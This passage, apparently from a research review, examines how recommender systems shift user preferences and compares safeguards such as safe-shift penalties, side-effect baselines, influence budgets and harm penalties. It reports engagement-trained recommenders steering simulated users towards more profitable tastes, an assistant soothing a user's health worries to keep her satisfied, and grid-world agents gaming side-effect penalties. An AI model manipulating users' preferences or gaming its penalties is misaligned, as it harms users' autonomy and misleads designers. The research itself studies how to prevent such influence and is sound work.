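To compare the estimates with true preferences, Carroll and colleagues had to simulate the users. In the simulation, preferences and items are both angles on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Users start with preferences near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

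Simulated users expect future feeds to exaggerate the present one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy. The rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. β also varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near these peaks choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The simulation thus incorporates Russell's idea that predictable users are more profitable. Under a random feed, users mostly drifted to the nearer peak. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon drove them to the farther one, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

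The log had 10,000 sequences of ten steps each, and the network trained on 7,500 of them. In half of the sequences, the feed at each step concentrated on one randomly chosen kind of content. In the other half, it showed the full range of content 80% of the time.

The benchmark was an oracle, a program that is given the exact rules for how the simulated users change and calculates the best possible estimate from the same choices. On sequences held back from training, the network predicted preferences and choices about as well as the oracle. It also predicted well how 1,000 users would drift under a purely random feed, which was not in the log, though half of the log came close to it. Its estimates of how particular users would have changed if they had been shown a different feed from the start were somewhat worse.

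The forecasts were much less accurate for the long-horizon recommender, which deliberately shifted users' preferences. It got a total engagement of 7.49 from the simulated users, while the learned model estimated 5.58. Scored by the users' initial preferences, the items they chose were worth −0.08 in total, but the model estimated 1.28. The model underestimated both how much engagement the recommender gained and how far users had moved from their original tastes. A safety check most needs to be accurate for policies like this one. The model still ranked this recommender below a safer policy, which may be enough for a warning.

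Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with a wrong choice model, by giving the network incorrect values of β around the circle. Its predictions stayed close to the oracle's when the errors were moderate and got worse when they were larger. Worse choice models also predicted users' choices less accurately, so designers could compare candidate models by how well they predict the choices recorded in real logs. But the choice model in this test had the right form, and only its values of β were wrong. A choice model can also leave out something that affects clicks, and it may then fit the log perfectly while describing the user incorrectly.

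### Boredom or a change of taste

Suppose a platform has shown someone only calm items for several weeks, and their click rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. Something outside the feed may have moved them from N to S, or they may still be in N and temporarily bored with calm items.

The logit formula gives the same click rate whether an item's value falls because of taste or boredom. If ignoring an item has value 0 and β is 1, a click rate of 0.5 means that a calm item is worth 0 to the user, and a rate of 0.3 means that it is worth about −0.85. The lower value could come from a taste of −0.85 and no boredom, or from a taste of 0 minus boredom of 0.85. In a choice model without a term for boredom, the whole fall appears as a change in taste.

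The two explanations fit the past data equally well and make the same predictions if the feed stays the same, but their predictions differ for other feeds. The table shows the expected clicks on the next ten items, assuming that boredom affects only calm items, disappears during a month away and takes more than ten items to return.

| Next ten items | User has moved to S | User is bored |
|---|---|---|
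| Calm, immediately | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Calm, after a month away | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Outrage, immediately | 8.0 | 7.4 |

For a platform that counts clicks, the last row shows near agreement, but the effect on the user differs. A user who has already moved to S gets what they now like, whereas a bored user is still in N until the first outrage item moves them to S. If boredom were mistaken for drift, outrage would score highest under a path-specific objective, because the baseline would wrongly place the user in S.

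One of the simulated environments in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) includes both processes. It shifts users' preferences according to what they consume, and it lowers their ratings for a topic they have seen too often in the last few steps. The programmer of a simulator knows which process caused a fall in ratings, but a log doesn't record the cause.

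### Evidence that separates the explanations

The quickest test in the example is to show one outrage item, which a user in S clicks 80% of the time and a bored user 20% of the time, but this test moves the bored user to S. Waiting avoids that harm. If the click rate on calm items returns to 0.5 after a break, the user probably has not moved permanently to S. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models boredom as depending on past exposures and the time between them, and gives a method for estimating, from a single sequence of data, how boredom builds up and fades.

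Recovery doesn't prove that the user was only bored, because influence can also wear off. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume that people drift back towards their original opinion when they stop clicking. In the version of their model without social influence, each item a user skips at least halves the distance between their current and original opinions. A gap in use can therefore show whether a change lasts, but a temporary change of opinion may look like boredom.

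If logs from many users show that people who watched a thriller yesterday are more likely to watch one today, yesterday's film may have given them a taste for thrillers, or they may have had that taste all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem of telling these explanations apart in economics to work by James Heckman in 1981. A recommender makes them harder to tell apart by showing thrillers mainly to people who seem to like them.

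Randomising what users see removes this confusion. If a platform picks users at random to see more thrillers this week, a later difference in how the groups respond to the same films must come from what they saw. Repeating the comparison after a month would show whether the difference lasts. Past policy changes can partly replace an experiment if they led the platform to show similar users different things for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

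A platform can also ask users what they want. Someone who wants a rest from calm items may say that they would like to see them again next week, and a user in S may say that they would rather have something else. The answers could be wrong, and there may be few of them, as in Kuaishou's surveys. But they are a different kind of evidence from clicks, so they can help distinguish between explanations that fit the clicks equally well.

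### What observation and intervention can prove

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the related problem of telling a user's preferences apart from the effects of a cognitive bias. In their setup, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

They first consider a static bias, in which the user perceives a real success as a success with probability a, and a real failure as a success with probability b, whatever they believed beforehand. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to the user to succeed at a rate of

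aμ + b(1 − μ)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, an option that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 52% of the time. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, facing an option that really does succeed 52% of the time, would make each choice with the same probability. A longer log doesn't help tell the two users apart, so no method that uses choices alone can reliably do better than guessing which user produced it.

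Intervention can reveal confirmation bias, in which people disregard failures more often the more they believe in an option. The observer makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough in the option, a finite number of forced failures can separate the two types with any desired reliability. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to reach their target of 90% separation. A gentler method, which interfered only when the user chose the option anyway, took 27 rounds.

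Biechy and colleagues conclude that robust alignment requires active intervention, but they don't prove, for any single kind of bias, both that observation fails and that intervention succeeds. They prove that observation fails for static bias and that intervention works for confirmation bias. The paper acknowledges that it leaves open whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. Forcing failures cannot reveal a static bias with b = 0, because at that value biased and unbiased users both perceive every failure correctly.

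Neither theorem covers preferences that change, and the tests used simulated users. Still, the static case shows that more data can't distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same data. A recommender can do more than a pure observer because it decides what people see and when. It doesn't have to make anything fail on purpose. Biechy and colleagues say deliberate failures would frustrate real users, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether.

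### Rules written by hand

Many researchers avoid estimating how users change and write down a rule instead. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that such rules should at least come from established findings in psychology. They formalise three. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γ(xₜ − uₜ)

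Here γ is the fraction of the distance that a user's preferences move towards each item shown. If γ is 0.1, ten similar items in a row move the user's preferences 65% of the way towards those items. Under operant conditioning, preferences move towards an item that was better than expected and away from one that was worse. Under hedonic adaptation, people's enjoyment returns to a baseline after a while.

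These rules give conflicting forecasts for someone who dislikes sport and keeps seeing it in their feed. The person could grow to like sport, like it even less if it disappoints them, or end up where they started. Experiments support more than one of these effects. In one that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's ratings of a product's shape rose by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale with each exposure, but by only 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song. Such studies cover seconds or days. Curmei and colleagues say their own formulas need testing on real data before anyone uses them to model a real system.

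Researchers can prove things about simple rules for how users change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already lean towards and away from the rest. Given someone's initial preferences and a rich enough catalogue, its algorithm finds a mix of items that leaves those preferences roughly unchanged. A designer worried about influence would want this guarantee, but it holds only for people whose preferences change as the rule predicts.

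### Models learned from real users

Carroll and colleagues tested their estimator only on simulated users. The best evidence that a learned model can predict how real people react to a changed feed comes from Netflix, where Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a choice model to two million users and about 7,000 titles. The model summarises each person's viewing history with a simplified form of the attention mechanism used in transformers, and adds a bonus to the value of any title that Netflix recommends. To estimate the bonus, they assume that recommendations are as good as random after controlling for all the information the recommender has about the user and the title.

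They then checked the model against a randomised experiment that made some categories more or less prominent for different users. They tested whether it could predict substitution, or how much a change in one title's prominence or availability affects how often people choose another. Its predictions correlated with the experimental results at 0.86.

This is a much harder test than predicting more behaviour under the same feed. But it measures what people choose when the page in front of them changes, and a model could predict that well while being wrong about how months of recommendations change someone's tastes. Designs that aim to remove influence need to separate the effect of past choices from tastes that people had all along, but Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in making that separation.

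### Language models as users

Researchers can simulate users with a language model instead of fitting a formula to clicks. The model can respond to items that no log contains and give reasons for its choices, which makes it attractive for testing new policies. Evidence is mixed on how well these simulated users match real ones.

*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with a randomised live test of two ranking policies on a large Asian shopping platform. Each simulator ran both policies on the same pool of 10,000 users. The table shows each simulator's estimate of the difference in click rate between the policies, as a multiple of the real difference.

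| Simulated user | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with no extra training | 0.004 |
| Customer-R1, a shopping simulator trained by reinforcement learning | 0.19 |
| OPTD, the method of Zhao and colleagues | 0.71 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.58 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.15 |

Depending on the simulator, the platform would have concluded that the new policy had almost no effect or twice its real effect. The best result came from OPTD, which trains a small model on real shopping sessions with guidance from a second model that is given a summary of what the shopper wanted. OPTD predicted a shopper's exact next action only 32% of the time, so a simulator can predict individual actions poorly and still estimate a policy's overall effect roughly correctly. However, the test compared only one pair of policies and measured click rate. *Mirroring Users* (2025) similarly found that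 training simulators on real feedback brought them closer to real preferences.

Language models seem to have particular trouble simulating how people change. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman et al., 2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. The study gave 12 open models the demographics and personality scores of 341 participants, along with what each participant had seen. The models' changes of belief correlated only weakly with those of the participants they simulated. Eleven of the 12 also moved towards the others' views more consistently than the humans did. A recommender tested on simulated users like these could appear to influence people more than it really would.

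Larger models may not solve this soon. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that most simulations of opinions and behaviour improve quickly as models grow. Models improved more slowly at predicting people's 2019 survey answers from their answers in earlier waves going back to 1986. The study tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't measure the best systems of late 2026.

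A simulated user's preferences can also shift for reasons unrelated to the feed. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) varied how active their simulated users were but meant to keep their tastes fixed. The more active users accepted items that didn't suit them in order to keep browsing, and their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed. An evaluator could mistake this for a change in taste or for a better recommender. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulator can also match every statistic about how people communicate and still get their decisions wrong, for instance because its instructions don't allow it to decline.

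None of these comparisons tests a forecast of lasting change in real people's tastes. Until a model correctly predicts the result of a long experiment on tastes, its forecasts of preference shifts depend largely on its assumptions about how people choose and change.

### Planning influence with the same model

A model that can predict how a feed changes people can also help a developer choose how to change them. Carroll and colleagues trained a long-horizon recommender entirely on their learned user model, with engagement as its only reward, and then ran it on the simulated users. Its total engagement was 6.40, compared with 5.71 for a myopic recommender and 7.49 for one trained directly on the simulated users. The items users chose scored −1.24 by their initial preferences, compared with 1.99 under the myopic recommender and −0.08 under the directly trained one. The learned model underestimated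 how much a manipulative policy would change users, but it was accurate enough to train such a policy.

Some researchers build user models to steer people. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes proactive recommendation, a field that guides users' preferences in a desired direction while trying to keep them satisfied. The benefits it lists include weaker filter bubbles and more effective advertising. It also notes that in most earlier work, it is unclear how the targets are chosen. Its own targets are meant to give items fairer exposure.

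*Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) steers simulated users towards a target item. Each time a user likes an item, the simulator moves their preferences a fifth of the way towards it, so five similar items move them about two-thirds of the way. Users get bored when at least five of their last ten clicks fall into one category, which limits how strongly the system can steer them. The recommender has to manage both preference change and boredom to bring a user round to the target, and a safety researcher would need to tell the same two processes apart in a log.

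Carroll and colleagues propose a safer training method that also uses the learned user model but adds reward terms that discourage unwanted shifts. If those terms are given zero weight, the same software produces the recommender that scored −1.24.

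## Penalising shifts in user preferences

A fixed user model and a path-specific objective change the reward so that the system gains nothing by changing the user. The third design still rewards engagement but subtracts a penalty when the user's preferences depart from a trajectory that the designers regard as safe. The system can still gain by changing users, but only if the reward from extra engagement exceeds the penalty.

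Farquhar and colleagues distinguish removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate state from making the agent avoid influence or keep the state constant. A penalty on preference shifts discourages side effects, such as the preference amplification that Kalimeris and colleagues analysed. But it also gives the system a reason to manage people's preferences, which can include preventing changes they would have made without the system.

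### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed such a penalty alongside their method for learning how users change. They list a few ways preferences might change that they more or less trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat anything far from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. Because no such list will be complete, they accept that the penalty will sometimes apply to harmless policies.

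They measure the distance between two courses of preferences as

D(u, v) = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step under the policy, and vₜ is what they would have been on the safe course. D is large when people enjoy items that they would not have enjoyed if they had changed only in the safe way.

Carroll and colleagues treat two courses of user preferences as safe. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences throughout, which the researchers call a very crude proposal because people change their minds all the time. In the other, preferences shift naturally, ideally as they would if the user had access to all content and could take it in. Nobody has data on such a user, so the researchers substitute the preferences a user would develop under random recommendations.

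The full objective is engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Each distance contains engagement itself, so the expression can be rearranged into a weighted sum of three scores for the same items:

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × current + ν₁ × initial + ν₂ × natural

The "current" score is the items' value under the user's present preferences, and the other two scores are the value the same items would have had under the user's initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues weight the three scores equally, which is equivalent to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third each. If ν₁ and ν₂ added up to 1, the user's present preferences would not count.

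The initial score is close to the reward from a fixed user model, and the natural score is close to a path-specific objective with a random default. Neither match is exact, because the user picks items from a slate and a user whose preferences have shifted picks differently.

### Scoring the calm and outrage feeds

In the two-state example, click probabilities can stand in for an item's value. A random feed soon moves most users to S, so under natural preferences the user is in N for only about two of the ten items.

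| Ten items scored by | Calm feed | Outrage feed |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Initial preferences | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Natural preferences | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Sum | 13.4 | 16.2 |

With only the first two scores, the calm feed scores higher, 10.0 to 9.4. Adding natural preferences reverses the result, because random recommendations would have moved the user to S anyway. The best plan under the full sum is one calm item followed by nine outrage items, which scores 16.5. A path-specific objective with a random default leads to the same plan.

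The result also depends on the catalogue. If only a tenth of the items were outrage, a random feed would move people much more slowly, and the calm feed would score higher, 14.3 to 13.5. Whoever supplies the content therefore partly determines what counts as natural, and on a real platform many of those people make what the current recommender rewards.

D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. In the clickbait version of the example, ten clickbait items get 3.4 clicks but score 7.0 by initial preferences, so D is −3.6 and the penalty becomes a bonus. With current and initial preferences weighted equally, the clickbait feed scores 10.4 and the calm feed 10.0, although the clickbait feed gets fewer clicks. The measure penalises changes that make people like what they see more and rewards changes that make them like it less. Using the absolute value of the difference would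 remove the bonus.

### Holding users still and pushing them back

Research on side effects had already found that the choice of baseline can create bad incentives. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied rewards of the form

r − β·d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty.

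If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to block changes it didn't cause. In one small grid world, an agent has to cross a sushi restaurant where a dish is moving along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt to prevent this.

A feed penalised for any departure from users' initial preferences could behave in the same way. Suppose users in N have a 10% chance of drifting to S with each calm item, and the platform also has bland items that users click 40% of the time and that stop the drift. Without a penalty, ten bland items get 4.0 clicks, fewer than ten calm ones (4.3) or ten outrage ones (7.4). If the system loses 0.5 for every item that leaves the user outside N, the outrage feed's score falls to 2.4 and the calm feed's to 2.2, but the bland feed's stays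 at 4.0. The penalty removes the incentive to push users into S, but it also rewards the system for serving duller items that keep them from drifting there on their own. Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly optimising their own measure of distance from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep users static.

The usual alternative is an inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It removes the reason to block outside changes but gives the agent a reason to undo its own good ones. In another grid world, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Natural preference shifts are a baseline of this kind. If a feed had helped someone drop a habit they would otherwise have kept, the system could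 reduce its penalty by restoring the habit.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a stepwise version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues found that a variant of it avoided both problems in their grid worlds when they combined it with a suitable measure of deviation. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later.

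However, a one-off penalty may not deter a system with a long horizon. In the two-state example without drift, the outrage feed leads the calm feed by 2.4 clicks after ten items, and the lead grows by 0.3 clicks with each further item. A one-off penalty of 3 for moving the user to S would outweigh the lead over ten items but not over 20, when the lead is 5.4.

### What the penalty did in simulation

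Carroll and colleagues tested their objective on the simulated users described earlier, whose preferences are angles on a circle. They trained some recommenders directly on these users and others only on the user model learned from logs. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users, calculated with the true rules for how users change. The last column shows what the learned model estimated the sum to be. (The reported sums differ slightly from the rows because of rounding.)

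| Recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on the simulated users* | | | | | |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | – |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | – |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| *Trained on the learned model* | | | | | |
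| Long horizon, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by almost a third, but the items users picked would have been worth nothing to them under their original preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe courses. The longer-horizon version then scored a higher sum than the myopic one, 16.05 against 12.90, presumably because avoiding a later shift takes planning.

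Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender and about 8% lower than with the unpenalised myopic one, which is closer to what a cautious platform might already use.

The oddity in the distance measure also appeared under the penalised policy, not just with made-up clickbait. The policy's items were worth 5.28 by users' shifted preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones, so D was −0.93, which raised the score.

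Training on the learned model worked nearly as well as training on the simulated users. This result is more relevant to a real platform, which could not train an untested policy on people. The learned model's scores were too high for both unpenalised recommenders and too low for both penalised ones. On those scores, the gap between the two recommenders trained on the simulated users was about 6, when the real gap was nearly 10. Both penalised policies still scored far above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues say that the ordering of the policies stays the same, but the two penalised ones swap places, since the one trained on the learned model scored better on that model, as one would expect.

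### How much depends on the set-up

The penalised systems are judged better by the same sum they were trained to maximise, so their high scores mainly show that the training worked. The unpenalised long-horizon system's low score is more informative, because it matches the large shift visible in the users' preferences.

The equal weights are chosen for convenience. Carroll and colleagues call the sum a way of hedging their bets about how much a change in preferences should count, because they think the answer should not be zero, which is what current systems assume. For the policies they trained, the exact weights matter little. If current preferences have a weight of 1, the penalised long-horizon policy beats the unpenalised one when the other two scores each have a weight above about 0.19, and the myopic policy beats it when each weight is above about 0.34. But a system trained with other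 weights would learn a different policy, and these figures don't show how it would behave.

The simulated world made the shifts unusually easy to detect. Carroll and colleagues chose it so that a long-horizon system would profit from manipulation, and they acknowledge that real settings may lack that property. Under random recommendations most users drifted towards 80°, while the profitable preferences lay around 270°, almost directly opposite. An item worth 1 to someone at 270°, a perfect match, is worth about −0.98 to someone at 80°. Manipulation therefore scored very low on the natural score. In the two-state example, however, random recommendations lead users to the same preferences as the profitable feed, and the natural score favours outrage.

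Recommending items at random removes the system's choice of what to show, but it doesn't reveal what people would do without a recommender. They might search, ask friends or follow particular authors instead. Even if researchers could measure how preferences change without a recommender, that might not be the right standard.

### How heavy the penalty must be

In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) use control theory to give a more general answer about weights, though with a simpler model of users. In their model, people's opinions respond to recommendations, to their neighbours and to their own underlying beliefs. The objective rewards recommendations that agree with a user's opinion, and penalises extreme opinions, strong recommendations, and departures from where opinions would settle without the recommender.

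With one user, one topic and a baseline opinion of 0, the cost to minimise at each moment is

qx² + ru² − exu

Here x is the user's opinion and u is the stance of the recommendation. The weights are q for the penalties on extreme opinions and departures from the baseline, r for the penalty on strong recommendations, and e for engagement. For a given opinion, the platform's loss is lowest when u = ex/2r, where it equals (q − e²/4r)x². This loss is lowest for moderate opinions if q is greater than e²/4r, but falls as opinions become more extreme if q is smaller. Because e is squared, a platform that doubles e and keeps r fixed has to quadruple q to compensate.

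Mariano and Frasca prove a version of this condition for many users and topics. They show that when the weights don't satisfy it, minimising the cost no longer guarantees stable opinions. They construct cases in which the optimal recommendations let opinions grow without limit, and one in which no optimal recommendation exists. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) adds a penalty on recommendations far from the user's present opinion, which can allow a design that narrowly fails the original condition to satisfy a revised one. With e = 3, q = 4 and r = 0.5, the original condition fails because it requires q to exceed 4.5, but a weight of 0.2 on the new penalty is enough to satisfy the revised condition.

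These results come from proofs and small worked examples. They assume that the platform knows everyone's opinions and how people influence one another, and that engagement keeps rising as opinions grow more extreme.

### Penalising harm instead of change

When designers can say which outcomes are harmful, they can penalise those directly without penalising other changes. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* models a platform that never recommends harmful items, but users who ignore its recommendations choose from everything available, including harmful content. The objective is the probability of a click minus λ times the probability that the user picks something harmful.

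If tastes are fixed, this penalty doesn't change what the system should recommend. The chance of harm is the chance that the user ignores the recommendations, multiplied by the share of their own choices that are harmful. Suppose that share is 10%, and the platform can recommend film A, which people click 80% of the time, or film B, which they click 75% of the time. The chance of harm is then 2% with A and 2.5% with B. A gets more clicks and has a lower chance of harm, so it is the better choice whatever λ is. A team that added a harm penalty but treated its users' tastes as fixed would still maximise clicks.

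Now suppose recommendations change tastes, so that watching films like A raises the harmful share of people's own choices to 20% and watching films like B lowers it to 5%. Harm becomes 4% with A and 1.25% with B. With λ at 100, as in the paper's main experiments, A scores −3.2 and B scores −0.5.

The paper's method calculates how a small adjustment to the recommendations would alter the tastes people eventually settle into. A more obvious method is to find the best recommendations for present tastes, work out the tastes they lead to, and repeat. Each round treats tastes as fixed while choosing what to recommend, so the harm penalty never affects the choice. The paper proves that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best policy.

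The experiments used tastes and film descriptions derived from real MovieLens ratings, with 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if its IMDb parental guide rated anything in it "severe". For action films, the new method got clicks 81.0% of the time and harmful choices 5.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% and 7.0% for the alternating method and 48.7% and 16.2% for random recommendations. It usually did better on both measures, though for fantasy films the alternating method got slightly more clicks with the same amount of harm. The experiments assumed that users' tastes move towards whatever they consume, so they don't test whether real viewers would respond this way.

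This design gives the system an incentive to change people's preferences, but only away from harmful content. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove any systematic incentive to manipulate preferences than reward a system for encouraging the "right" ones. Designers may find it easier to defend steering people away from severe violence than away from particular political views.

### A budget for influence

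A penalty sets a price on influence, and a system will pay it if the engagement is valuable enough. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits instead. They compare a user's expected preferences under the policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where θₜ is the user's preferences at step t and d is some measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget, B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit, δ. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to restrict the speed of change. As written, it restricts how far a user may be from the baseline at any one moment, however slowly they got there.

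In the two-state example, let Δ(t) be how much the probability that the user is in S when item t appears differs from its value under the calm feed. The outrage feed puts the user in S for nine of the ten items, so it uses 9 units of budget. With a budget of 3 and no limit on single steps, the system does best by showing outrage from the start to a randomly chosen third of its users. This raises average clicks from 5.0 to 5.8 and stays within the budget, because the budget applies to expected preferences. Averages can also hide polarisation, since a feed that is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes may leave their expected opinion unchanged.

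If designers applied the budget to each user's actual course, the system would show six calm items and four outrage ones, and get 5.6 clicks. Every user would end up in S, because the budget doesn't count anything after the tenth item. A single-step limit below 1, applied to each user in the same way, would prevent the move to S.

Kanwal and Tran present the rule as a formal sketch and report no experiments. They let designers choose the distance, the baseline and both limits, and suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention in some cases, and the influence of a human tutor for educational software.

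## Which changes in a user count as undue influence

Kanwal and Tran let designers choose the baseline for an influence budget. That choice determines which version of the user's preferences is used to judge the feed. A fixed user model uses only the preferences the user had when the platform fitted the model. A path-specific objective uses the preferences the user would have developed under a default feed. Using a plain click reward also involves such a choice, because it counts whatever the user has come to like by the time of each click.

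Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and even less clear if the assistant has since been soothing her worries about her health because training taught it that this would leave her more satisfied. She ends up content with her diet and the assistant, but when she made the rule she would have been horrified by this outcome.

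### When the reward function changes

To state such problems precisely, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change. Their model has five parts:

- s is the state of the world.
- θ is the user state, here meaning whatever affects how the person judges the system's actions.
- a is the system's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
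- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state θ would give to that step.

This model gives each step a separate reward for every user state, including states the person is not in at the time, whereas an ordinary decision process gives each step only one. In everyday life, too, a sober person can have firm views about how friends should treat them when they are drunk.

Carroll and colleagues argue that making the user's state, θ, part of the world's state and using a single reward function doesn't settle which of the user's states should be used to evaluate each step. If the proposal means evaluating each step by the user's state at that step, it is one debatable answer among several. Otherwise, it leaves the question open.

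A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The two-state example is normatively ambiguous. If we use click probabilities as rewards, ten calm items score 5.0 and ten outrage items score 2.0 for a user in N, but they score 3.0 and 8.0 for a user in S, so the calm feed is best for N and the outrage feed is best for S.

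### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The man whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories, mentioned earlier as a case of lock-in, is called Bob. At each step, the system either leaves him alone or shows him a conspiracy theory. Showing him one puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob give these rewards:

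| | Leave Bob alone | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best for both the original Bob and the influenced Bob. Over three steps, the original Bob would score always leaving him alone at 30 and constantly exposing him to conspiracy theories at −300. The influenced Bob would score leaving him alone at −300 and constant exposure at 300. Each also applies his view to times when he is in the other state, so the original Bob wants no conspiracy theories even if he later comes to believe in them.

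If each step is scored by how Bob values it at the time, exposure loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Over H steps, exposure earns 100(H − 2) and leaving him alone earns 10H, so exposure earns more when H is at least 3.

Adding up the rewards of the original Bob and the influenced Bob makes sense only if both use the same scale, and Carroll and colleagues see no easy way to ensure that. The original Bob's −100 may seem too small if he minds so much. Over 100 steps, a first reward of −10,000 would be enough to make exposure not worthwhile. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own figures in reply, and the two could go on like this forever.

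### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

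Many people would side with the later Diana here, though some would call the nudge paternalistic. But her case has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Any rule based only on these must treat the two alike, so it can't be right about both if the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could complete the model by collecting every missing fact from people in the form of rewards. They accept that these facts matter. One could argue that the designer should therefore include them in the rewards, for example the fact that conspiracy theories mislead people and exercise does not. But a social media feed may influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and a different fact may be decisive in each case.

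### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each based on a different view of who should judge. In the table, "inaction" means the policy of doing nothing, and the last column gives the closest design or practice to each objective already discussed.

| Objective | How it judges a policy | Appeal | Weakness | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Adds up the rewards the user gives at each step, in their state at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards making people easier to please | Reinforcement learning on clicks |
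| Final reward | Scores every step by the user's state at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores everyone the user was before the system changed them | One rating for a whole conversation |
| Initial reward | Scores every step by the user's state at the start | Later approval earns nothing | Locks in old preferences, and can still favour changing the user | Fixed user model |
| Natural-shift reward | Scores each step by the states the user would probably have been in under inaction | Allows for change without rewarding the system for causing it | Can't credit improvements on the natural course | Path-specific objective with an inaction baseline |
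| Constrained real-time reward | Uses real-time reward, but allows only policies under which users change just as they would under inaction | Rules out influence | May allow little except inaction | Influence budget of zero |
| Myopic reward | Scores each action by the user's present state and ignores later steps | The system can't plan to change anyone | Can still cause harm in one step, as clickbait does | Ranking by the next click |
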